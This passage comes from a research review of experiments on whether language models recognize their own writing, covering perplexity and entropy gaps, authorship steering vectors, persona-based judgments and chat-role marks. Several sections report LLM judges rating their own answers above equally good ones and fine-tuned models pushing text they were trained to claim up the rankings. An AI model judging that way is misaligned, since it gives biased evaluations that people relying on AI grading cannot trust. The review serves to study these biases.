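Length is arguably a legitimate clue. If a model tends to write long answers and post-training has taught it this, it uses real knowledge of its habits when it guesses that the longer answer is its own. But that knowledge is very limited, and it doesn't help when the other model also writes long answers. A longer text doesn't necessarily help either, as the ten models did worse on 500 words than on 100. Most of them were already answering with a fixed bias, which the longer text strengthened for some.

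The position of a text in the conversation also matters. St. Amand and colleagues placed texts either in the user's message, as material to judge, or in the model's own earlier turns, as if it had just written them. Models did worst with a single text in their own turn. Of these arrangements, that one is closest to the health institute's review, where the model looks back at its own page with no other page to compare it with. The match isn't exact, because the competing text was another model's and much shorter than a review, and because the researchers told the model in the question that someone might have replaced its answer.

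### Picking one's own text or the better one

Davidson and colleagues proposed that models pick the best text, and the 2026 experiments allow a more precise test of this idea. St. Amand and colleagues rated each model's strength by its Elo score on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. As in chess, models that win more often have higher scores. With texts in the user's message, each 100 points of advantage over the rival author raised a model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when texts were shown in pairs and by 6 when they were shown singly. Across the four arrangements, the gap in strength explained between 23% and 34% of the variation in a given model's accuracy on a given kind of text.

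They also asked the models which of two texts was better, in almost the same wording as the question about authorship. For pairs, the answers to the two questions were closely correlated, with one explaining 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text. For single texts, the range was 4% to 75%.

To control for quality, one can use the same data to estimate how a model would do against a rival with an equal Elo score. The table gives these estimates for five of the models and the average across all the models.

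| Model | Pair in the user's message | Single text in the user's message | Pair in the model's own turns | Single text in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen 3 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all models | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |

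Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on several kinds of text, yet its estimate in pairs is 64%. Most of its opponents were stronger, so a tendency to pick the better text worked against whatever self-recognition it had. Of the 23 models and modes in the first column, 21 are above 50%.

St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition involves more than judging quality. That is probably right for the best models, but the correction for quality is incomplete. Arena scores measure people's preferences, so two models can have equal scores while each rates its own answers higher. A model that picks the text it prefers would then beat chance without recognizing anything. The scores also cover many kinds of requests, so two models with equal scores may still differ a lot at writing summaries or code. The experiment also did not control for length.

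In paired comparisons, stronger models were better at picking out their own text, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.80 between Elo score and accuracy. When St. Amand and colleagues compared only models within 20 Elo points of each other, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. This suggests that stronger models do better mostly because more of the text they have to reject is worse than their own. The evidence is weak, though, because few comparisons were left and many of them were between models from the same company.

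### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above text that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied recognition to find out whether it causes this tendency.

Panickssery et al. (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summary out of a pair. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models exceeded 90% accuracy. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it favored them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, followed the same relationship.

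This correlation does not show which causes which, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. They did try one direct intervention, labeling each summary with its author and then swapping the labels. On the BBC articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to favoring the summary labeled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection. So a model that is told it wrote a text may favor it for that reason, but the experiment does not show whether a model works out authorship without being told.

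Bai and colleagues argue that self-recognition can't be the main reason models favor their own text, because they found that models can't recognize it. They think familiarity with the style is a more likely explanation. Their argument depends on that finding, which the 2026 results weaken for several models.

In the most informative experiment, St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, to claim text by Qwen 3 30B as its own. When it then ranked answers to 805 instructions from a standard benchmark, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places on average. When they trained Qwen to claim the text of a larger GPT-OSS model, it moved that model's answers up by 0.33 places. After training on its own text, GPT-OSS moved its own answers up by as much as 0.76 places and Qwen by as much as 0.45, but Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in five of seven conditions.

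These two models preferred whichever text they had learned to call their own. But the training taught them to choose a certain style when they saw two texts, and they may simply have kept choosing that style when the question changed to quality. The effect was largest when the training format was closest to the judging task, as this explanation would predict.

### What a correct answer shows

The false-authorship experiment also shows how little a correct "I wrote this" needs to involve, since a few hundred examples were enough to make a model give that answer about another model's prose. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng used "self" only to mean that the same model had produced the text, and did not claim that the model had any representation of itself.

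Some successes come from clues other than ordinary style. On a few of the security questions, some models picked out their own answers more than 90% of the time. Those answers often opened with a stock preamble, refused the request or had unusual formatting. GPT-OSS 120B did much better than usual on single answers to sensitive questions, probably because it refuses most of them. A model that has learned that it tends to refuse such questions does know something about itself, but that knowledge doesn't help it recognize a page of its own medical prose.

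A false belief matters to the institute as much as a true one, because the model abandons the world without AI if it comes to believe that an AI wrote the page. GLM-4.5, which claimed nearly half of what it read as its own, might claim the human foreword too. A model that attributes good writing to itself might claim any foreword that is well written. GPT-5 claimed almost nothing, but its answers don't show whether it had no suspicion or just too little to say "yes". Even a suspicion too weak to change its answer could affect what it writes next.

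## What do models go by when they judge authorship?

A model that correctly answers "I wrote this" may just be going by how easily it can predict the text. It may also go by style, length or content, by what it learned in post-training about its own habits, or by whether the text sounds like the Assistant. Experimenters have trouble separating these cues because they tend to occur together. For instance, a model trained to write in one style will also predict text in that style more easily.

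### Predictable text

Perplexity, the usual measure of how predictable a text is to a model, is e raised to the average surprise per token. An average surprise of 1.21 nats gives a perplexity of 3.35, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.35 equally likely tokens each time.

The best-known argument that models go by predictability comes from research on self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight models judge pairs of answers from 33,000 conversations on which people had voted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Four of the six open models tested for the effect of predictability, measured by perplexity, favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, at a given difference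 in perplexity, it hardly mattered whether one of the answers was the judge's own. The researchers concluded that models prefer their own text because it is familiar to them.

This evidence has gaps. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but the researchers had to leave it out because they could not obtain its perplexities. One open model, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others were, yet it slightly undervalued its own. More importantly, nobody asked the models who wrote the answers, and a judge can favor familiar text without having any view about its author.

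Ackerman and Panickssery did ask the Llama-3-8B chat model about authorship, and found that predictability was a poor guide to its answers. When the model and a person had continued the same text, the model's version had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs, so always picking the more predictable text would have been almost perfectly accurate. But the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choice was only −0.04, and it never exceeded 0.16 across all the comparisons, which covered several kinds of text and several rival authors. Usually, the model was slightly more likely to claim text that was harder for it to predict.

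Both results can be true, because preferring a text and claiming to have written it are different judgments. But predictability probably does not fully explain preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failed answers with how often they wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48 for code and 1.03 for medical advice, though a third benchmark showed no self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges score an identical text differently depending on whether a label attributes it to them or to another model, a difference that familiarity with the text cannot explain.

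Pombal and colleagues also found more self-preference when the judge recognized the answer as its own. For code, the ratio was 1.88 for recognized answers and 0.72 for the rest. But preference is weak evidence of recognition, because a model may claim an answer because it likes it, and much apparent self-preference may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for the replacement too, and this accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

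A text's perplexity also depends on what the model reads before it. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tried to distinguish a model's short summaries of BBC articles from human ones. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random model summary above a random human one, so guessing gets 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity scored 99.2% when the model read the article and instructions before the summary, but 47.9% when it read the summary alone. A simple classifier that used the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it reads, still scored 99.2% on the summary alone.

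The activations therefore contain a signal about authorship that perplexity does not capture. But Ardoin and colleagues trained the classifier on labeled examples, and it only had to separate machine text from human text. The model itself may not use this signal when someone asks it who wrote a summary.

### Wording, length and opinion

Small changes of wording can make a model less likely to recognize its own answer. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer reading-comprehension questions and explain their answers, then pick out their own answer from a pair. When the model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, replacing two words of its answer with synonyms made the model less likely to recognize it, especially among the stronger models.

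Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that models rely on superficial style. However, replacing a model's chosen word with a synonym also tends to make the text less predictable to that model, so the experiment cannot separate style from predictability.

In a more informative experiment, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges then picked out their own answer more often, although this should have been harder if they went only by style. Mahbub and Feng think that once the style was the same, the models went by which answer they agreed with. Agreement is a reasonable cue, since a model's earlier answer probably expresses an opinion it still holds, but it would also lead the model to claim any text it agrees with.

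Content matters especially for short texts. Ackerman and Panickssery normally showed the model the source article and the instructions along with the summary. Without them, the Llama-3-8B chat model could no longer recognize its own summaries, and for one-sentence summaries it was right only 40.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It apparently needed the article to predict which facts it would have included. For continuations of about 400 tokens, it did equally well with or without the context.

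### What post-training adds

The Llama-3-8B chat model used length to identify its own text. The base model's news summaries were also longer than the human ones, but it treated length as a sign that someone else had written them. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that, without post-training, the base model had to guess what the difference in length meant, and guessed wrongly.

They then looked inside the chat model for what connects such cues to its answer. At each token, a model like Llama keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. A direction in the residual stream is a pattern of numbers that can be present to varying degrees.

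The researchers started with 734 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and with confidence. Each pair had one text by the model and one by a person. They asked the model about the same texts again in a multiple-choice format, varying the wording and balancing which letter meant "me", and kept the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts. They then averaged the model's activations for its own texts and subtracted the average for the human texts to get a vector for authorship. They removed the parts of this vector that reflected only saying "A" rather than "B", "Yes" rather than "No", or "I" rather than "he".

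Adding a multiple of such a vector while the model runs is called steering. At the 16th layer, adding a suitable multiple made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting the vector made it deny writing any of them. The steered model took credit for a newspaper passage about election lawsuits and, in a separate test, said it was Optimus Prime, a robot made by Tesla. Adding the vector had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it did not simply make the model agree more. Subtracting it had a modest effect on that task.

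Steering can force an answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so the effect of removing the vector matters more. When the researchers removed it from the residual stream, the rate at which the model claimed authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. In another experiment, they added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not where the model answers. This made the model more likely to claim the text, and when the model saw two texts, the vector could change which one it chose.

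The texts that activate the vector most strongly are cheerful and conversational, while rude comments and technical jargon activate it in the opposite direction. This contrast looks like the one between what post-training rewards and what it discourages. In the base model, too, model-written texts activate the vector more than human-written ones, but the strength of the activation is unrelated to its answers about authorship. Post-training may therefore have connected a distinction in style that the model already represented to its concept of itself.

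The vector is still only part of the explanation. For the chat model's own continuations, the vector's activation correlated only weakly (0.11) with the probability the model assigned to having written them. Removing the vector from the texts lowered the probability of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

### Judging as a pirate

If post-training teaches a model to treat the Assistant's style as its own, its judgments should change when it plays someone else. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model read one-sentence summaries of news articles, among other texts, and answered "Me" or "Someone else". There were about 30 texts in each condition. These are the results when the model judged as the ordinary Assistant:

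| Source of the text | Probability of answering "Me" |
|---|---|
| The model itself, at temperatures up to 1 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| The base version of the model | about as high |
| The model writing as a librarian | 0.89 |
| The model writing as a pirate | 0.05 |
| People | near 0 |
| Famous texts the model had memorized | near 0 |

The model could predict the memorized texts, which included Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, with great confidence but almost never identified them as its own, so predictability alone cannot be the cue. These texts are unusual, however, because the model has learned who wrote them. Asvin G. found that it was also good at naming famous authors from short passages, and that it seemed to use some of the same mechanisms for this as for recognizing its own writing. The model may still rely on predictability when the author is unknown.

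In the main experiment, the model summarized the same 30 articles as each of 22 personas, such as a professor, a surfer, a samurai and a dragon. Each persona, and the unmodified Assistant as a 23rd judge, then read all the summaries, which produced a probability of "Me" for each of the 506 combinations of judge and writer. When a persona judged its own text, this probability averaged 0.78, and no other judge gave a higher probability for that text. Sober personas such as the librarian and the professor tended to claim one another's text, and theatrical personas tended to claim one another's, but neither group claimed much of the other group's text.

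The Assistant's own judgments followed a simple pattern. Let H_e(text_g) be the model's average entropy per token when it has been told to be persona e and reads a summary by persona g. The entropy gap for persona p is

ΔH_p = H_Asst(text_p) − H_p(text_p)

The gap is large when the Assistant is much less certain than the persona about what comes next in the persona's text. Across the 22 personas, the gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the probability that the Assistant answered "Me". (An initial set of ten personas gave −0.88.) The distance between the model's average activations as the Assistant and as the persona predicted the answers even better, with a correlation of −0.88 at the best layer, the fifth of 80. The correlation was at least 0.74 in size at every layer.

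These correlations are strong, but the personas were chosen to differ widely in style. Almost any measure of how much a text sounds like a pirate would probably predict that the Assistant disowns it. The correlations are weaker evidence about subtler cases, such as a summary by another company's assistant.

### Comparing with the Assistant

The simple pattern did not hold when the judge was a theatrical persona. The model gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 when it judged the dragon's summaries as a pirate, but only 0.30 when it judged the pirate's summaries as a dragon. Similarity cannot explain this difference, because the distance between the two personas is the same in both directions.

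The obvious extension of the entropy gap compares the judge with the actual writer, H_e(text_g) − H_g(text_g). It worked for personas close to the Assistant but not for the theatrical ones. For these, a comparison with the Assistant did better:

ΔH_A(g; e) = H_Asst(text_g) − H_e(text_g)

The formula gives a large value when judge e is more certain than the Assistant would be about what comes next. To check whether the Assistant was special as a reference, Asvin G. replaced it in the formula with each of the other 22 personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 references.

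Asvin G. proposes that the model performs something like a likelihood-ratio test, a standard way of deciding between two explanations by asking which makes the evidence more probable. Let q_e(x) be the probability that persona e would write text x. The model would compute

log q_e(x) − log q_Asst(x)

and lean toward "Me" when the result is positive. In words, it asks whether the text is more like the character it is playing than like the Assistant. It doesn't ask whether some third character fits better. Invented numbers show how this could produce the asymmetry:

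| Text | Log-probability as dragon | As pirate | As Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence by the dragon | −60 | −80 | −100 |
| A sentence by the pirate | −101 | −60 | −100 |

When the pirate judges the dragon's sentence, the result is −80 + 100 = 20, so it claims the sentence, even though the dragon is a far better explanation. When the dragon judges the pirate's sentence, the result is −101 + 100 = −1, so it leans against claiming it. The results differ because a pirate might use archaic, theatrical prose, while a dragon is no more likely than the Assistant to say "arr" or "matey".

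Asvin G. suggests that the Assistant is the alternative because telling the model to be a pirate shifts its activations from their usual position, which is the Assistant. The model could recover the Assistant by undoing this shift, but the prompt has no information about how to become the unknown writer. The Assistant also has a special place in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which finds a direction in models' activations that measures how close a persona is to the Assistant.

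Asvin G. did not test this hypothesis causally. The evidence is a set of correlations from one model, and they are weaker here than for the Assistant's own judgments. A rule fitted to all but one of the judges predicted the remaining judge's answers with an average correlation of 0.47. The measurements also used entropy, whereas the likelihood ratio depends on how surprising the actual words are.

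Another difficulty is that the hypothesis does not yet explain how the ordinary Assistant recognizes its own text, which is the case that matters most. When the Assistant is the judge, the proposed test compares it with itself and always gives zero. Asvin G. tried the base model as the reference instead, but it was not an especially good one for judges close to the Assistant. For the Assistant, Asvin G. falls back on a comparison with the actual writer, which the other personas supposedly cannot compute.

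Another experiment fits the idea that the model updates its beliefs about who is writing. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. When it then read these answers as an ordinary assistant, its average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as when it read them in the role it had written them in. The difference shrank as it read on, as it would if the model were gradually working out who was speaking. But any model that adapts to an unfamiliar style would show the same pattern.

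### Steering before the text begins

Asvin G. also steered the model along a direction related to entropy while it judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 by people. Without steering, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. Steering every token toward low entropy raised both averages to about 0.99, and steering toward high entropy lowered both to about 0.05.

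Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary, such as the instructions. Steering only those tokens toward low entropy raised the probability that the model claimed a human summary as its own from 0.16 to 0.71, and hardly changed the probability for summaries it had written. Steering only the summary never made the model claim a human text. In either direction, it lowered the probability that the model claimed its own summaries to about 0.06.

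Asvin G. suggests that the model keeps a running average of its certainty and uses it when it answers. A simpler possibility is that steering the instructions changes how likely the model is to say "Me" at all, while steering the summary mostly distorts the text it is judging. These explanations are hard to tell apart with 40 summaries. The result also differs from the Llama-3-8B result, where changing the activations of the judged text was enough to make the model claim it. But that experiment used a smaller model and a vector built from authorship judgments.

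Asvin G. and Lindsey try to reconcile the findings on predictability by suggesting that Wataoka and colleagues measured an implicit kind of recognition, tied to entropy, while Ackerman and Panickssery measured an explicit kind that works differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey's evidence for two mechanisms comes from models reporting prefills. But steering the same 70B model along an entropy-related direction can change its explicit answer about who wrote a finished summary, so the two kinds of recognition may be less separate for authorship than for prefills.

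### Text the Assistant could have written

The base model result may be the most important one for the health institute. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own, apparently treating them, in Asvin G.'s words, as "something I could have produced". It also claimed the librarian's summaries but denied writing the pirate's, although it had written both. Its answer seems to depend on whether its Assistant could have written the text rather than whether it did.

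A one-sentence summary leaves little room for differences in writing style, so longer texts might reveal differences that these summaries could not. The smaller Llama could still tell its own text from its base model's, but the base model's output was sometimes incoherent, which would have made this easy.

If the 70B model's habit extends to longer texts, it could misjudge who wrote both the institute's foreword and the review. It might take the foreword for its own if a staff member wrote it in clear, even-tempered prose. It might also fail to recognize a review it had just written in the voice of an eccentric professor. The result for an ordinary medical review is harder to predict, because the 70B model claimed text by sober personas, but technical jargon pushed the smaller Llama's authorship vector toward "someone else".

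## Do models continue their own text differently?

The most important question for the health institute's review is whether a model's predictions change because it wrote the text it is reading. To measure this, Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded how uncertain models were about each next token as they read, then compared texts the model had written with texts it hadn't.

A post-trained model held conversations on 30 topics, with a small Qwen model playing the user. The median entropy of its next-token predictions was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web text. A model has an entropy of 0.02 nats when, for instance, it gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3%. At 1.74 nats, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens.

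This contrast alone is weak evidence about self-recognition, because the two kinds of text differ in many other ways. A reply to "How do vaccines work?" is an orderly explanation, while web text includes advertisements, forum threads and lists of spare parts. The reply also follows a question that makes its subject clear.

Post-training also makes models more certain in general. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this in *LLM Probability Concentration* with the branching factor, which is e raised to the average entropy and can be read as the number of plausible options per token. Post-training typically cut it by a factor of two to five over a whole output, but the drop could be much larger at the start, for example from 12 to 1.2.

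### Five models read one another's answers

To remove most of these differences, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder, how to make a good cup of coffee and what consciousness is. A program then fed all five models' answers to each model token by token and recorded the model's prediction at every position. The next token always came from the answer, even where the model would have written something else. Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers.

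Each of the five readers had its lowest entropy on its own text. One model writing more predictable prose doesn't explain this, because all five readers would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. Nor does one reader being more confident overall, which would have lowered its entropy on every model's answers. If each reader's lowest value had fallen on a random writer, all five readers would have had their lowest entropy on their own text about once in 3,125 times.

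It also matters that the measure was entropy, because surprise depends directly on who chose the words. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) sets out the standard identity. When a reader R scores text by a writer G,

average surprise = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

Here H(G) is the writer's entropy, and KL(G‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by differences between the writer's and the reader's predictions. When a model scores its own samples, the divergence is zero, so low average surprise on its own text can follow from the formula alone. The entropy of a model's prediction is fixed before the next token appears, so if it differs between two texts, something in the text so far has changed how sure the model is about what comes next.

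Asvin G. and Lindsey summarize the overall effect as entropy three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy. The gap nearly disappeared in models with about 2 billion parameters and was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. At each token, a gap of 0.1 nats means the model is effectively choosing among about 11% more tokens when it continues text it didn't write, and a gap of 0.4 nats means about 49% more. Both are far smaller than the 1.72 nats between chat and web text, so most of the initial contrast must have had other causes.

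### Whose turn it is

Chat models receive a conversation through a template, which marks which words belong to the user and which to the Assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey presented the answers in the Assistant's turn, in the user's turn, and as plain text without a template. Entropy was low mainly in the Assistant's turn, and it was lower still when the text there was the model's own. It was also lowest when the model ran as the default Assistant rather than as another character.

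This suggests that part of the effect comes from the role and part from the words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the role alone in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They placed each of 150 neutral descriptions, 49 to 65 tokens long, word for word in an Assistant message, a user message and a system message, where developers put instructions. The tested models had not generated these texts, so any difference had to come from the role label.

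In 13 of 25 open models, a text produced distinct activations when it was in the Assistant's turn rather than in the user or system role. Seven of the 13 could also identify, when asked, which messages were in their own turn. In those seven, moving a text from the user or system role to the Assistant's typically changed the next-token predictions 5.1 times as much as moving it between the user and system roles. The ratio was 1.3 for the six models that had distinct activations but could not identify their own messages, and 0.46 for the twelve without distinct activations.

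For comparison, the researchers also swapped one ordinary word for another in a sentence introducing the text, such as "hospital" for "school". In the seven models that could report their own turns, this typically changed the predictions 8% as much as moving the text from the user's turn to the Assistant's. In one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of the Assistant label didn't fade from the first third of the text to the last, although the difference between the user and system versions halved.

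Li and colleagues then edited the mark directly. At each layer, they found the eight directions that best separated the Assistant version from the user version, and overwrote the activations along those directions with values from the user version. This left 6% to 26% of the difference in predictions, while the same edit along random directions left 92% to 97%.

A model may therefore continue a text differently just because the text is in its own turn, so experimenters have to hold the role fixed when comparing authors, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did within each format. This experiment doesn't show that the Assistant label lowers entropy, because it measured how far apart the predictions were, and two predictions can be far apart without one being more confident.

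The mark can also depend on trivial details. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to earlier Assistant messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and had the model answer without reasoning, the number of layers that carried the mark on the message text fell from all 64 to 9, and the probability that the model claimed such a message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

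Size does not determine which models have this mark either. Two models with 9 billion parameters had it at every layer, while five with 27 to 36 billion had it at none. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B also lacked it, so it presumably comes from training. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, where a model has to keep its own records apart from everything else, but they have not compared models before and after such training.

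This makes the format part of the institute's experiment. If the foreword is in the user's turn and the review is in the Assistant's, some models will treat them as coming from different sources based on the format alone.

### Base models show no gap

Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with base models and found no gap. A base model's predictions were about as uncertain on its own text as on text from elsewhere.

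This is the result that bears most directly on Hubinger and colleagues' proposal, because base models are the closest we have to pure predictors. A perfect predictor would show no gap, because its samples would be indistinguishable from real text. Real base models are imperfect, but their flaws apparently do not make their predictions noticeably more certain on text they generated.

A related experiment measured entropy over the course of a text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B wrote 20 continuations of web text at each of several temperatures. Its entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1 but fell as the text grew longer at lower temperatures.

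Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their experiments, the branching factor usually declined as a model wrote, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. They attribute the decline to models' general tendency to narrow their predictions as they condition on their own output.

Their sampling method may explain part of the disagreement. They sampled at temperature 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", this would exclude "that", which has a probability of 0.08. The remaining words would have an average surprise of 1.10 nats, compared with an entropy of 1.21 nats before truncation. Truncation therefore makes a text more predictable than the model's entropy would suggest, as a low temperature does. The prompts may matter too, since a model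 that has just received a task has more to decide in its first sentence than one that is halfway through a web page.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens, which made the branching factor jump. It fell again as the model continued, and they attribute the fall to the model reading its own output. However, they compared the model's own text with gibberish. Gibberish would make any model uncertain, and coherent text after it would probably reduce that uncertainty no matter who wrote it. To isolate the effect of authorship, the replacement would have to be coherent prose by someone else. Asvin G. and Lindsey made that comparison and found no gap in base models.

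The null result is limited because equal entropy does not imply equal predictions. A model that gives A a 90% probability and B a 10% probability has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and so does a model that gives A 10% and B 90%. A base model could therefore, in principle, switch from predicting a human doctor to predicting an AI writer with no change in its average entropy. The result makes it less likely that a base model treats its own text as special, but it doesn't show whether the model's predictions still reflect the foreword.

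### Which stage of training produces the gap

Since base models have no gap and post-trained models do, some stage of post-training must create it. The developers of OLMo-3 32B, a larger relative of the 7B models described earlier, released a checkpoint after each stage, and Asvin G. and Lindsey gave these checkpoints the same 20 questions. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization were enough to produce some of the gap, before any reinforcement learning.

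This surprised them because they think self-recognition helps a model only once its own predictions become its input, as in reinforcement learning. A model that can tell it is writing the text might then use that knowledge to plan. They therefore expected the gap to appear when the model begins to learn from its own answers. But supervised fine-tuning uses example answers fixed in advance, and Asvin G. and Lindsey classify direct preference optimization as also learning from text that the model is not producing at the time. Neither method exposes the model to the consequences of its own words during training.

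They instead suggest a cascade that doesn't require the model to recognize itself. Training on example answers makes the model more confident about text in the Assistant's format, so when it writes in that format, it produces more tokens that it strongly expected. Models tend to become more certain after expected tokens, which narrows the next prediction further, and the process repeats.

Work on branching factors offers some support for this, since it shows that the same two stages narrow a model's predictions in general. In OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor on creative stories by 42.3%, and preference optimization reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, preference optimization had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. In another series of checkpoints, fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference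 training each lowered it further, to 2.17. Yang and colleagues did not compare a model's own text with other text, but the gap may be mostly a side effect of this narrowing.

Asvin G. and Lindsey think preference optimization could also have spread the effect beyond the Assistant's turn, because it rewards the model for producing preferred answers rather than for predicting accurately. They leave open whether reinforcement learning creates a different kind of recognition from the one they measured. That question matters more now that developers rely on reinforcement learning to train agents.

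### How one token changes the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied single tokens to see how a text can make a model more or less certain. They gave the model a fixed context and recorded the entropy H of its prediction. They then appended one token w, with surprise S, and recorded the entropy H′ of the next prediction. Because the context was fixed, any change had to come from w. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks of the model's prediction. In one example, the top choice was "were", "lived" was also likely, and "built" was less expected but still plausible.

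They did this in three settings: a post-trained Llama-3.1-70B about to begin its answer to each of the 20 questions, the same model reading 50 passages of web text without a chat template, and the base model reading the same 50 passages. In all three, the results fell roughly on a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The quantity (S − H)/H is the relative excess surprise. It is zero when the token's surprise equals the average expected under the model's prediction, positive when it is higher, and negative when it is lower. The left side is the relative change in entropy. The coefficient a measures how strongly entropy changes with excess surprise, and it was similar in all three settings. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token of exactly average surprise. It was close to zero for web text in both the base model and the post-trained model, and strongly negative in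 the chat setting.

The table applies the formula to "So long and thanks for", where H is 1.21 nats. The coefficients are invented for illustration, with a = 0.3 throughout, β = 0 for web text and β = −0.4 for chat.

| Appended token | Surprise S | Relative excess surprise | New entropy, web text | New entropy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "all" | 0.82 | −0.32 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| A token of exactly average surprise | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
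| "that" | 2.53 | +1.09 | 1.61 | 1.12 |

On web text, an expected word lowers the entropy and an unexpected one raises it. In chat, the entropy falls in all three cases. With these coefficients, a token would need a surprise above 2.82 nats, or a probability below 6%, to make the model less certain than before. (The formula describes an average over many contexts, and a particular word can open or close possibilities for reasons of its own.)

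The line also accounts for the base model's behavior at different temperatures. At temperature 1, the surprise of the model's own tokens equals H on average, so the average excess is zero. Since β is also near zero, the entropy stays flat. At a lower temperature, the tokens' average surprise is below H, so the entropy drifts downward.

The intercept is hard to interpret because Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the chat setting only at the start of the answer, where the first word often settles how the sentence will go. The web passages had no such starting point, so the intercept could partly reflect the position and not the chat format. The intercept also can't be the same at every token. If β were −0.4 throughout an answer, an entropy of 1.21 nats would shrink to less than 0.01 after ten tokens of average surprise, but real answers still contain choices at that point.

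Another concern about *a* is statistical. Because both sides of the equation are divided by H, data pooled from many contexts would show some correlation even if S and H′ were unrelated. Varying the token while keeping the context fixed reduces this problem, and a different kind of experiment largely removes it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted the model's activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged the activations within each group. The averages formed a curve ordered from low surprise to high. The researchers then steered the model toward different points on the curve without changing the text. Steering toward high surprise raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and steering toward low surprise lowered it. So the model's internal record of surprise affects how certain it is, independently of the text.

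The activations contain a similar record of the model's own entropy, but it had almost no influence on the output. Steering this record across its range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the output's entropy by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. If the record controlled the output's entropy, the change would have been close to 0.93 nats. The model therefore seems to adjust its certainty based on how well it predicted the last token rather than on the record of its own entropy.

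A small experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests the same thing, based on models' outputs rather than their internals. They gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by one message about how things were going. The models' next-token predictions were more spread out when the message was random noise or described an event that had upset the plan than when it described everything going as expected. The effect was smaller in models with heavier post-training.

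### Surprise can produce a gap without any author

The formula and the identity for average surprise together give a simple explanation of the main results. This explanation is inferred from the fitted line, and Asvin G. and Lindsey have not tested it as a whole.

For a reader with entropy H(R), the average excess surprise on someone else's text is

H(G) − H(R) + KL(G‖R)

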